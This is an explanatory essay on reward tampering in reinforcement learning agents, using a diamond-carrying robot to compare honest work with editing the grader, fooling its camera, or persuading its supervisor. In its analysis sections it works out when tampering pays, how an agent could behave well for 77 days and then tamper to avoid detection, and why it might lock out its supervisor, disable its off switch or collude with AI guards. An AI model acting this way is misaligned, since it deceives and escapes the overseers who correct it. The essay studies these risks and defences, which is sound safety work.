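# Keeping an AI Agent's Reward Signal Out of Its Model of Itself

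## How a planning agent is built and where its reward comes from

Reinforcement learning methods train a machine, called an *agent*, by scoring what it does. The agent acts on its surroundings and receives a number, the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. A chess program may receive 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The reward stands in for something people want done, but an agent can sometimes raise the reward without doing it. In *reward tampering*, the agent does this by interfering with whatever produces the reward: the scoring program, the sensors that feed it, or the people who decide what the program should count.

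Researchers have proposed two ways to build an agent that has no motive to tamper. The agent can judge predicted futures by its current scoring rule, or its model of itself can leave out the score. Both approaches change particular parts of an agent, so this section describes those parts first.

### The parts

A robot's job might be to carry diamonds to a goal area. An overhead camera films the area, a program counts the diamonds in the picture, and the robot receives one point for each diamond counted.

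A planning agent compares courses of action before it takes one. To do this, it needs a *world model*, the part that predicts what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. For example, the robot's world model might predict that a diamond pushed left will stop at the wall. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term now covers video generators and learned simulators as well as the predictive models of control engineering, and that a world model in any of these senses need not capture every aspect of the environment. The control engineering sense is the one that matters for planning. The *self-model* is the part of the world model that represents the agent itself. The robot's self-model represents its arm, its battery and its position, and perhaps also the fact that a program is counting its diamonds.

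The *grader* is whatever turns events into a score. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) points out that it may be a human supervisor or an automatic program. In some systems it is a model trained on human judgements. The *reward function* is the rule the grader uses to score its input; here the rule is "count the diamonds in the picture". The *reward signal* is the number that reaches the agent or its training process. It usually matches the reward function's output, but a loose cable can turn a 3 into a 0 without changing the function.

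Reward signals are often rare and late, so most agents also learn a *value function*, an estimate of how good a situation or plan is, trained on past reward signals. A robot standing next to a diamond with a clear path to the goal area has received no reward yet, but a well-trained value function gives its situation a high value. Training a value function requires *credit assignment*, the process that determines which concepts or actions a reward signal makes more attractive. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of an owner who comes home to a mess and says "bad dog". The dog has to work out which of the day's actions earned the reprimand.

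The *planner* proposes candidate plans, runs each through the world model, scores the predicted result and picks the plan with the highest score. Depending on the design, the score may be a prediction of the reward signal, the output of the reward function applied to the predicted result, or the value function's estimate.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, describes an agent that is partly programmed and partly learned. Programmers write the source code that sets up a world model, a value function and a planner as separate components, along with the rules by which the first two learn from experience. An engineer can therefore locate the value function in memory and still be unable to read it. The world model is no easier to read, because its learning algorithm finds patterns, then patterns among those patterns, and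 stores them as unlabelled items, none of them tagged "diamond". Byrnes's agent also cannot query the reward function about hypothetical cases ("what would I get for ten rocks?"), so it has to learn about the function by observing it in operation. Other designs allow such queries.

Even the world model is easy to locate only because the designers built it as a separate component. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) contrasts this design with *model-free* agents, which learn to act without a component for prediction. Researchers have nonetheless reported internal "maps" in some model-free navigation agents.

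### How the grader gets into the model

The reinforcement learning textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. This always includes the computation of reward, because that computation defines the task. The agent may know a good deal about how its reward is computed, but it must not be able to change the computation at will.

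This is harmless for a program that plays chess, but for a robot in the same building as the computer that grades it, the line holds only if locks and passwords keep the robot out of that computer, and they may not. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) calls an agent *embedded* if it has no clear boundary between itself and its environment. Such an agent can act on the machinery that scores it just as it can act on diamonds.

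Designers don't have to build any of this into the world model. A model trained to predict what the robot will see does badly if it leaves out the robot, because the robot's own actions cause much of what it sees. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) argues that the agent is the one thing involved in all of its actions and inputs, so an efficient encoding of its history will benefit from some internal symbol for the agent. The same reasoning applies to the grader. If someone parks a crate under the camera, a model that has learned only that diamonds bring points will predict the wrong score, while one that represents the camera and the program will predict the right one.

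A little experimental evidence supports the part of this that concerns the self. In *From Prediction to Self*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Ye (2026) trained a very small recurrent network to predict a fluctuating signal. In one condition the network's own output altered part of the signal, and in the control condition random noise with matching statistics did. An extra training objective pushed both versions to represent whether they were currently acting, and both learned to (95.3% and 91.9% accuracy). After Ye removed that objective and ran the networks for another 5,000 steps, the version whose actions had real effects was still 94.9% accurate, while the control had fallen to 53.9%, close to chance. It seems that the network kept a representation of its own activity where that representation helped with prediction.

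In another test in the same preprint, Ye looked for a readable trace of having *recently* acted. A simple probe detected it only 12.3% of the time, even though the network's predictions took its own actions into account. So a system can use facts about itself without storing them in a readable form. This was one toy network with fewer than 100,000 parameters, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, an engineer who plans to remove something from an agent's self-model should not expect to find it all in one readable place.

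*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives more general support by proving that any agent which performs well enough across a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. Performing well enough means keeping regret, the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible, below a bound. The proof supplies an algorithm that recovers the model from the agent's behaviour, so the result also covers model-free agents. The recovered model's error shrinks as the agent gets better or its goals get more complex. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, though the model recovered from them is less accurate.

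None of this proves that the agent's model must include the grader. The theorem is about the environment in which the agent pursues its goals, so it applies to the grader only if the grader is part of that environment. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, rely on a looser claim, that a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually learn most relevant aspects of reality "whether the designers want it to or not". Byrnes says only that an agent may come to know of its reward function. The model seems more likely to include the grader the more capable the agent is and the more the grader affects what the agent observes.

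### Four plans for one robot

Everitt and Hutter study tampering in a small grid puzzle where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The intended reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. In one variant, two tiles hold the reward weights for diamonds and rocks, and each weight flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its tile. A third tile represents the user, and visiting it sets both weights to the values the user intended. In another variant, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own field of view, and they stay there wherever it goes.

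The diamond-carrying robot faces the same possibilities in a building. The example now includes a supervisor, who watches the goal area through the same camera as the grading program and has the authority to change that program. The robot has four plans.

| Plan | What the robot does | What the camera shows | Diamonds delivered | Grade received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Carries diamonds to the goal area | 3 diamonds | 3 | 3 |
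| Program | Edits the grading program so that it outputs 10 | An empty goal area | 0 | 10 |
| Camera | Holds a picture of 10 diamonds before the lens | 10 diamonds | 0 | 10 |
| Supervisor | Delivers 10 rocks and talks the supervisor into counting rocks | 10 rocks | 0 | 10 |

A little notation shows where the plans differ. Write *s* for the state of the goal area, *O* for the way the camera turns that state into a picture, and *R* for the reward function. The grade is then

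*r* = *R*(*O*(*s*)).

The action Work raises the reward *r* by changing the state *s*, as the designers intended. The action Program replaces the reward function *R*, so the contents of the picture no longer affect the grade. This is called *reward function tampering*.

Camera is *input tampering* because it breaks the link between the goal area and the picture while leaving *R* unchanged. Everitt and Hutter define *O* over the features that matter to the task, so this counts as tampering even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. The number of diamonds on the floor no longer determines the number in the picture. Some variation in that relationship is acceptable, such as when the camera pans or the light changes. Tampering begins when the relationship leaves the range that the designers intended.

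Supervisor also changes *R*, but through the person entitled to change it. The grading program counts rocks because someone with the authority to make that decision made it, and no password on the grading computer would have prevented this. Everitt and Hutter treated this *feedback tampering* as a separate category in 2019, and a later revision of their paper includes it in reward function tampering. Keeping it separate is useful because a defence that protects the program's code does not protect the supervisor's judgement.

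The robot could also leave all three alone and write a 10 into the memory cell where the reward signal arrives. Majha and colleagues list this as a distinct route. As with Program, the grade is 10 whatever the picture contains.

### Bad rules and broken graders

An agent can also collect unearned points without tampering with its grader. Google DeepMind (2020) defines *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In the standard example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored highly while losing every race. Suppose the robot's program gave a point each time a diamond crossed into the goal area. The robot could then earn 10 points by carrying one diamond in and out ten times. The fault would lie in the rule the designers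 wrote, since *R*, *O* and the supervisor would all be unchanged.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) mentions a bug in some Super Mario environments that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. In principle, an agent could use the bug to redefine the score. A better-written scoring rule, which would have fixed the boat race, would not help here because the agent could overwrite that rule too.

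The boundary between gaming and tampering is less clear than these examples suggest. Everitt and Hutter count input tampering as a special kind of gaming, because the agent gives the reward function false input but leaves the function itself unchanged. They also concede that the mathematics of a decision problem doesn't mark any action as tampering, so someone has to specify which part of the world counts as the grader and what the agent may do to it. Accidents blur the boundary further, as when a house robot in an example from Everitt and colleagues discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reward. Their paper classes the shower, the boat race and deliberate hijacking as *reward corruption*, which covers any gap between the reward an agent observes and the true reward its designers intended.

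The older word for tampering is *wireheading*, and writers disagree on what it covers. It goes back to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which an electrode in a rodent's brain directly stimulated "reward". Majha and colleagues apply it broadly, to corrupted observations, altered reward functions and hijacked signals. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves it for direct tampering with the reward signal, which would exclude all four of the robot's plans. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, use it for any manipulation of the measurement process and class it as a subset of *reward hacking*. Another post, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, tries to separate the several meanings of that term. A claim that a design "prevents wireheading" is therefore hard to assess until its author says whether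 the design would stop Program, Camera or Supervisor.

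## Why an agent that predicts its grade may tamper with the grader

A *reward-predicting agent* is a planning agent that scores each plan by the reward signal it expects the plan to bring. If the diamond-carrying robot works this way and predicts correctly, it scores Work at 3 and Program, Camera and Supervisor at 10 each. It then picks one of the three plans scored at 10, none of which delivers any diamonds.

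The argument that such an agent will tamper with its grader has four premises:

1. The agent's world model includes the process that produces the grade.
2. The agent ranks plans by their predicted grade.
3. Some available plan raises the grade without accomplishing the task.
4. That plan still comes out on top once the agent has counted its costs and risks.

If all four premises hold, the agent tampers with the grader even if nothing in it malfunctions. The second premise is true by definition of an agent that predicts its reward, but researchers disagree about whether training produces such agents.

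The designers' intentions give no protection here. Since the grade is *r* = *R*(*O*(*s*)), the planner looks for the plan *a* with the highest expected value of

*R*ₐ(*O*ₐ(*s*ₐ)),

where each subscript marks something the plan can affect. The planner compares only the totals, however a plan arrives at them.

Everitt and Hutter make the same point with causal diagrams, which draw an arrow from each cause to its effects. They say an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the agent's action to its reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent's reward function lies on such a path, so the agent may have a reason to tamper with it. The path doesn't guarantee a reason, because if the reward function already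 gave every state the maximum score, for example, the agent would gain nothing by changing it. In their grid puzzle, an ordinary agent does gain by tampering, and its best policy is to set both weights to +1 and then collect rocks and diamonds.

### Two hypotheses about where the grade comes from

An agent's world model can include an explanation of the grade and still be too simple to lead the agent to tamper. Every grade the robot has received matched the number of diamonds on the floor, so it could conclude that delivered diamonds cause grades. It would then predict a grade of 0 for Camera.

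An agent needs to know little about its grader to tamper with it. Its model of the world may leave the grader out, because an agent inside its environment is smaller than that environment and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of all of it, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*. But to choose Camera, the robot needs to predict only that a picture of ten diamonds will bring a 10, and it can do that without knowing any of the grading program's code.

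The premise also doesn't require the agent to model itself. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, as their example of an agent outside its environment. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, and each program outputs a reward along with an observation. Some of those environments contain a camera and a grading computer, so AIXI can consider tampering with either device even though it cannot represent its own workings.

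Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would not stay with the simple model. They find that an agent that learns about its goal from what it observes can never separate the message from the thing the message refers to. If people send it a large reward because something in the world pleases them, it may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

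Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the reasoning in an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that accurately displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. This assumes away the problem of writing a good scoring rule. The agent still has to receive the number, so its designers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the digits and passes them on as reward.

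Two hypotheses now fit everything the agent has experienced. The *distal* (far) hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box. The *proximal* (near) hypothesis is that it equals the number in the camera's image. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always been the same, so more data of the same kind will not show which hypothesis is right. For the robot, the distal hypothesis is that its grade equals the number of diamonds in the goal area, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number in the picture.

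An experiment can distinguish the two hypotheses. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter suggest that the agent could put a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The agent would receive the number on the paper, which would refute the distal hypothesis. The test could not favor the distal hypothesis, because the reward comes through the camera. The robot could run the same test by holding up a picture of one diamond while the goal area was empty.

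The agent might then consider hypotheses that place the reward even closer to its own computer, for example, that the reward is the number sent down the wire after the program reads the digits. These also fit the past data, and the agent could test each one the same way, by changing the later stage while leaving the earlier one alone.

### What has to be true for the agent to run the test

Cohen's argument rests on six assumptions. Four concern whether the agent will discover the proximal hypothesis and act on it, and two concern whether it could take control of its reward against human opposition.

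Cohen first assumes that an advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person does. His example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each game working out what earns points. He accepts that an agent with one narrow job may perform well without such reasoning, so the assumption applies to agents that must work out new tasks as they go.

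The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes seeking information when that is worthwhile. In Cohen's example, the agent should not bother testing two hypotheses if one is a billion times more likely than the other and the agent cares only about its next five rewards. He expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that plan this way, but he does not consider this inevitable, since he has designed an agent that plans differently.

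Next, the agent must not start out overwhelmingly convinced of the distal hypothesis. Cohen thinks a chess program would fail this condition, because "I am rewarded when I win" is a far simpler theory than one involving a planet, a computer and people who could change the result. An agent that works among cameras and computers already has to represent them, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity to its model.

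One of the interviewers suggested teaching the agent the difference by covering the camera during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would have to tell it through some signal, such as a button. The agent could then hypothesize that its reward is the number the camera sees except when someone presses the button, which fits the new data perfectly. Each such exception makes the proximal hypothesis more complicated, and Cohen thought it worth investigating whether designers could complicate it so much that the agent would never give it serious weight. This assumption seems the most open to dispute of the four because it depends on the agent's starting biases, which vary with its training and its surroundings.

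Finally, the test must be cheap. A small calculation for the robot shows how the price, the agent's beliefs and its planning horizon interact. Suppose it gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 10 per cent. Camera then has an expected grade of only 1, which is worse than Work. But suppose the robot can spend a day on the test, giving up that day's 3 points, and can collect 10 instead of 3 on every later day if the hypothesis turns out to be true. With *N* days left including the test day, and ignoring the chance of discovery, the test pays when

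0.1 × 7 × (*N* − 1) > 3,

which is the case from six days upwards. At a probability of 40 per cent the robot wouldn't need a test at all, since Camera would already have an expected grade of 4.

A *myopic* agent, which maximises only its next reward or its next few, would therefore often skip the test. Cohen regards myopia as one of the more promising ways to escape his conclusion. He would be fairly comfortable with an agent that cared only about the next hour, but he worries that it might break the clock to stop the end-of-hour signal from arriving. If it could, designers would have to consider how long the agent needs to break the clock rather than how long it needs to seize power.

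He also suggests making the agent pessimistic. Such an agent keeps many plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model that predicts the lowest reward. If a plan is unlike anything the agent has tried, some model will usually predict a low reward, so the agent tends to avoid radically new plans, including new ways of interfering with its reward.

The argument rests on assumptions, as Cohen acknowledges. He says it replaces uncertainty about the future with uncertainty about whether those assumptions hold. The argument gives good reason to expect the first premise to be true of a far-sighted, general agent that investigates its surroundings, but much less reason to expect it of a chess program or a trained habit.

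### Ways to earn the grade without doing the task

The third premise fails if the agent can't reach the grader. Everitt and Hutter note that tampering can occur when the agent acts in the same environment that computes its rewards. This is clearest when an agent keeps learning while in use. They expect many of their results to apply in some form to agents that learn from previously collected data, but do not work out the details.

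Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical examples suggest that an agent might be able to tamper with its reward in many ways. In one, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. In another, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. Everitt and Hutter argue that since people can see how these tricks would increase reward, there is no reason in principle why a capable learning system could not see it too.

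Tampering is less attractive when the robot steers by the same camera that is used to grade it, because a picture held in front of the lens also blocks the robot's own view. Everitt and Hutter observe that an agent that shares its observations with the reward function has some reason to keep them informative. The robot loses that reason if it has a separate camera to steer by.

Designers could also cap the grade at 3, so that Program would earn no more than a successful day's work. The robot might still prefer Program, because work can fail. If Work succeeded nine times in ten and earned nothing otherwise, its expected grade would be 2.7, less than the 3 the robot would get from a reliable edit to the program.

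### What the risk of discovery changes

So far the robot has tampered without consequences. Suppose instead that the supervisor catches it with probability *p* and sets its grade to 0. Tampering then has an expected grade of 10(1 − *p*), and it beats honest work when

10(1 − *p*) > 3,

that is, whenever *p* is below 0.7. The supervisor would have to catch more than seven attempts in ten to make Work the better plan.

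More generally, if honest work earns *w* and successful tampering earns *T*, tampering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being caught, *p*, is below 1 − *w*/*T*. If the robot could write 100 into the program instead of 10, the supervisor would need to catch it more than 97 per cent of the time. If tampering still earned 10 but honest work earned 9, a detection rate just above 10 per cent would be enough. Designers can therefore weaken the motive to tamper by making the reward for honest work close to the highest reward available.

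They could also punish the robot. If the supervisor takes away *L* points when the robot is caught, the threshold falls to 7/(10 + *L*), so a penalty of 60 points deters the robot at any detection rate above 10 per cent. But the grader has to apply the penalty, and a robot that has rewritten the program may also have rewritten the part that subtracts points. Everitt and Hutter point out that once the original reward function has been replaced, it cannot punish the agent.

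The value of *p* also differs between plans. Program may leave a trace in the computer's records, and the picture of the goal area will show no diamonds. Camera is harder to notice, because the supervisor watches through the same lens that feeds the program and so also sees ten diamonds. Under Supervisor, the person responsible for catching the robot has already approved the change. A planner that predicts these differences will choose the plan its overseers are least likely to detect.

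Now suppose the job lasts 100 days and the supervisor has a 5 per cent chance each day of catching any tampering under way, after which the robot earns 0 until the end. The supervisor will probably catch a robot that tampers from the first day within a few weeks. Such a robot earns only about 189 points on average, compared with 300 for honest work, so the fourth premise seems to fail.

The robot does better by working honestly for 77 days and tampering for the last 23, when it has little future reward left to lose. This plan earns about 363 points in expectation. An observer who watched for the first two months would see only honest work. If an agent can predict when tampering will become worthwhile, its good behaviour over a long trial is therefore weak evidence that it has no motive to tamper.

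### Why the agent would protect an altered grade

In the 100-day calculation, the daily chance of discovery is fixed. If the robot could reduce it to zero, tampering from the first day would bring 1,000 points, so the robot would gain more than 600 points by making itself impossible to correct. It might change the password on the grading computer, lock the supervisor out of the building or disable its own off switch. The robot need not be hostile to the supervisor to do any of this. Each step raises its predicted grade because the supervisor is the most likely cause of a return to 3 or 0.

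A tampering agent that did not plan ahead would be useless but probably harmless. The rats with electrodes in their brains did not plan ahead, and Everitt and Hutter recount that they pressed the button so persistently that they forgot to eat and sleep. But an agent that plans for its future reward has a reason to look after whatever keeps the reward coming.

Interviewers from Hear This Idea asked Cohen why an agent would go to so much trouble when it could change a value in its own memory. He answered that this would not maximise its reward for long, since people would notice and shut the agent down. To keep the reward high, the agent would have to alter the value and also prevent anyone from restoring it.

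In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter extend this reasoning to threats other than people, such as asteroids and cosmic rays, which could also damage the camera. The agent can always spend more energy on reducing these risks, so Cohen and Hutter expect it to compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth and to build a fortress around its camera. The gain from each extra defence may be tiny, but in the interview Cohen describes an agent that would still act to cut its chance of losing the maximum reward from one in a million to one in ten million.

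Cohen's argument here relies on his last two assumptions. The first is that an agent with a rich enough set of possible actions could probably gain the power to secure its reward, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would find out how. The second is that such an agent would probably beat weaker opponents in any winnable contest. When the interviewers objected that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, Cohen agreed that it is very hard, but his claim is about agents considerably more capable than people.

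Cohen also doubts that a less capable agent would cause a smaller version of the same disaster. An agent that can't overcome human opposition would expect people to switch it off as soon as it did anything alarming, so tampering would be a poor way to maximise its long-term reward. The 100-day robot partly supports him, since the risk of discovery deters it from tampering for 77 days, but it eventually tampers. Cohen's reasoning also assumes that the agent judges its chances accurately. An overconfident agent would tamper too soon and do whatever damage it could before someone stopped it.

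The claim about energy holds only if the agent cares about reward far into the future and loses no reward by using resources. A robot whose job ends after 100 days has no reason to build an asteroid defence, and one that loses points for every unit of electricity it uses would eventually stop adding locks. The weaker conclusion, that a tampering agent has reason to resist correction for as long as it expects further reward, requires only that correction would lower the agent's grade and that the agent can do something to prevent it.

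### Locking up the grader

An obvious defence is to remove the agent's access to the grader. Designers can put the grading program on a separate computer, encrypt the reward signal on its way to the agent and guard the building. These measures make tampering more likely to fail. If a failed attempt earns the robot 0, the measures deter it when its best attempt has less than a 30 per cent chance of success.

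A secure computer blocks the Program route, and encryption stops the robot from forging a 10 in transit, but neither blocks the Camera or Supervisor routes. The designers can't close those two completely, because a grader needs information about the goal area to grade the robot's work, and a program that nobody can change will keep any mistakes it started with.

Cohen thinks that using other AI systems to guard against tampering fails if the guards also maximise their own reward, because a more advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them in return for their silence. He sees no reason for them to refuse, but he doesn't consider that they might not trust the stronger agent to keep its promise once it no longer needed them. Still, designers who rely on such guards are depending on distrust between machines, which is hard to verify.

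Cohen's own proposal combines isolation with myopia. It seals the agent in a room with the human operator who rewards it. The agent can act only by displaying text, and it maximises only the reward it receives before the operator opens the door. The session ends early if a monitor detects a possible information leak. The agent can learn from earlier sessions without trying to increase reward in later ones. The older idea of an AI in a box differs because the AI talks to somebody outside, who could carry out its plans while it is still collecting reward.

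The sealed room does not prevent tampering, since the agent could still manipulate the operator into rewarding false answers. Cohen considers this bad but not disastrous, because the agent gains nothing from what the operator does after leaving. The drawback is that the agent can be useful only through what the operator understands, so it could advise someone on how to move diamonds but could not move them itself.

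Everitt and Hutter do not expect isolation or encryption to keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable. Any realistic task needs a complicated mechanism to check whether the agent has done it, and a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. These defences don't change how the agent ranks its plans. Successful tampering still ranks highest, so they have to withstand the best attack the agent can devise, including attacks the designers never thought of. Everitt and Hutter prefer designs in which tampering does not raise the score the planner uses, because a more capable planner would then have no more reason to tamper than a weak one.

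## Whether training produces an agent that wants its reward signal

The robot in the tampering argument ranks plans by their predicted grade because an engineer wrote that rule into its planner. Many agents have no such rule. Their designers choose a reward function and a training method, and the agent's goals, if it has any, come from training. Textbooks often describe such an agent as trying to maximise its reward. If that were right, the argument's second premise would be true of every well-trained agent. Several researchers think it is a mistake to treat the cause of an agent's behaviour as its goal.

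### Reward as a cause of behaviour

The best-known objection comes from Alex Turner, who doubts that training usually produces *reward optimizers*. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner uses this term for agents that reliably prefer getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The diamond robot would be one if it chose Program, which gives it a grade of 10 but no diamonds, over a day of carrying diamonds with the grading computer unplugged.

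He starts with what a reward does inside the agent. The robot sees a diamond, closes its gripper, rolls to the goal area and receives a reward. Training then strengthens the computations that led to the delivery, such as recognising diamonds and steering towards the goal. If none of those computations concerned the grade, training doesn't strengthen any thought about the grade. The robot may later work out that editing the grading program would bring a 10, but that wouldn't motivate a robot that cares about diamonds. It even has a reason to leave the program alone, because the reward for editing would strengthen the habit of editing, and it would then deliver fewer diamonds.

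Turner allows for one route to reward-seeking. If someone eats pizza while thinking about friends and the nearby shop, the reward strengthens those thoughts. If they are instead thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", the reward strengthens that thought, and they come to care a little more about reward itself. He expects capable agents to have some desire for reward, but as a secondary motive.

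A common counterargument is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that pursue reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the spread of an organism's genes, and produced people who mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal area is the only red thing in the building, training favours reaching red things just as strongly.

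Another counterargument relies on theorems showing that certain learning algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. These proofs hold only if the agent tries every action, and an agent that did this in a real building would soon wreck itself.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to *policy gradient* methods that don't use a world model. These methods directly adjust a network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. His argument therefore doesn't apply to a planner programmed to pick the plan with the highest predicted reward.

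### What an imperfect grader selects for

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in a reply to Turner in the comments that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. He therefore expects gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network, to select the reward-seeking policy. The two policies earn different rewards whenever the grader makes mistakes. If the camera can't see one dark corner of the goal area, a robot that wants diamonds delivered will leave some there and lose points, while a robot that wants the grade will avoid the corner.

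Lukas Finnveden added that small mismatches would be enough if they were always present. An agent graded by people could almost always do slightly better by working out what they would score highly. Ajeya Cotra, in Cold Takes' *Appendices* to an essay on AI takeover, puts the burden of proof on those who expect a powerful model not to act for reward because, in her view, they are claiming to know a particular way gradient descent consistently falls short of the best solution.

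Turner objects that such arguments show which policy would score higher without showing how training would reach it. Later work tries to identify when training would do so. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats a motivation as a pattern that favours actions predicted to lead to a particular result. Wanting reward, wanting the task done and wanting something else that good behaviour during training would help achieve can all produce highly rewarded actions, so reward alone does not determine which of these motivations training produces.

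*Physics of RL*, a forum post from 2026, turns the competition into a small mathematical model. *Physics of RL* divides an agent's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't. If *p* is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, *a* the average reward of such attempts and *b* the average reward of the rest, the expected reward is

*J* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

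Training can raise *J* by making reward-seeking more frequent or by improving either kind of attempt. Suppose *p*, *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1, and training adjusts their log-odds. The push towards more reward-seeking is then *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*), and the push towards better ordinary attempts is (1 − *p*)*b*(1 − *b*). If the robot reasons about its grade once in a thousand attempts (*p* = 0.001), with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4, these are about 0.0004 and 0.24, so the push towards better ordinary attempts is about 600 times as strong. The push towards reward-seeking disappears once *b* reaches *a*.

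Training on many tasks can reverse this. Skill at carrying diamonds won't help the robot sort mail, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards could help with both. If that habit carried over perfectly and the ordinary skills didn't carry over at all, 600 such tasks would make the two pushes equal at the start. The model therefore predicts that reward-seeking prevails only when the diversity of tasks exceeds some threshold, and that this threshold is higher if reward-seeking was rarer at the start.

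The post warns against taking the details of its model seriously, since the model assumes, among other things, that ordinary skill does not improve reward-seeking attempts. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic carries over between tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. If an agent's ordinary skills are that general, task diversity gives reward-seeking much less of an advantage.

Language models start with a higher *p* than the robot. Turner once argued that an agent would learn about reward too late for it to become a main goal. He has since dropped this argument because language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary training won't by itself produce a reward optimizer.

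In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that a model's tendency to side with its grader trended upwards on some tasks during a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. They define reward-seeking as sensitivity to beliefs about what the grader rewards, which is much less demanding than Turner's definition. A model can meet it by writing code in the style it believes the grader rewards, without any inclination to tamper. They also explain that more training might not remove the tendency, because training doesn't penalise a model that earns high reward by correctly anticipating the grader.

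A model that is clearly oriented towards its training process does not necessarily want reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that leads directly to well-rewarded behaviour, and that several similar goals share this advantage. One of these, described in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, is a desire for strong reinforcement of each individual action rather than high reward over the whole episode. Models with these different goals could behave the same way in training but quite differently when given a chance to tamper.

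### Finding the reward channel by planning

A robot trained by policy gradients has to edit the grading program by chance before training can reinforce the edit. A planner can find the edit by predicting its effects, and it may also explore deliberately, as in Cohen's argument that a capable agent would test where its reward comes from. Preventing the first accidental edit therefore protects less well against a planner.

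Turner thinks foresight could also help an agent keep its current goals. He imagines an agent that has been trained with rewards for eating raspberries and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth a hundred times as much reward. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, it can stay out of the maze and avoid the experience that would change it.

Jacob Cannell objected that an agent that can foresee how a reward would change it must also be able to foresee the reward, and that a sensible planner would seek that reward. He bet that EfficientZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, would take the blueberry, but he reported no test. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a broader objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

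The blueberry dispute seems to be about how the agent scores the outcomes it foresees. Cannell's agent scores the maze by predicted reward, so it goes in, while Turner's scores it by what past training has taught it to value, which is raspberries.

### How a concept acquires value

Byrnes argues that an agent whose planner relies on a learned value function usually tries to achieve something, but generally not a high reward signal. He explains this in terms of credit assignment.

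Suppose the robot pushes its first diamond into the goal area. The item in its world model that stands for "diamond in the goal area" is active, and the untrained value function predicts no reward, but the robot receives a reward of 1. Because the prediction was too low, credit assignment raises the value of whatever thought was active at that moment, in Byrnes's first approximation. The planner will then give a higher score to the next plan that involves a diamond in the goal area.

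In a simple mathematical version, the value of a plan is a weighted sum

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

where each *x* measures how much of a concept the plan contains and each *w* is the value attached to that concept. When a reward *r* arrives, every weight changes by

Δ*w* = *α*(*r* − *V*)*x*,

where *α* is a small learning rate. A concept that is absent from the thought (*x* = 0) gets no credit, and no concept gets any when the reward matches the prediction. Byrnes's argument needs only these two features, and a real value function would be far more complicated.

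On this account, an agent wants its reward signal only if its world model contains a concept of the signal and credit assignment has attached positive value to that concept. The first condition can hold without the second.

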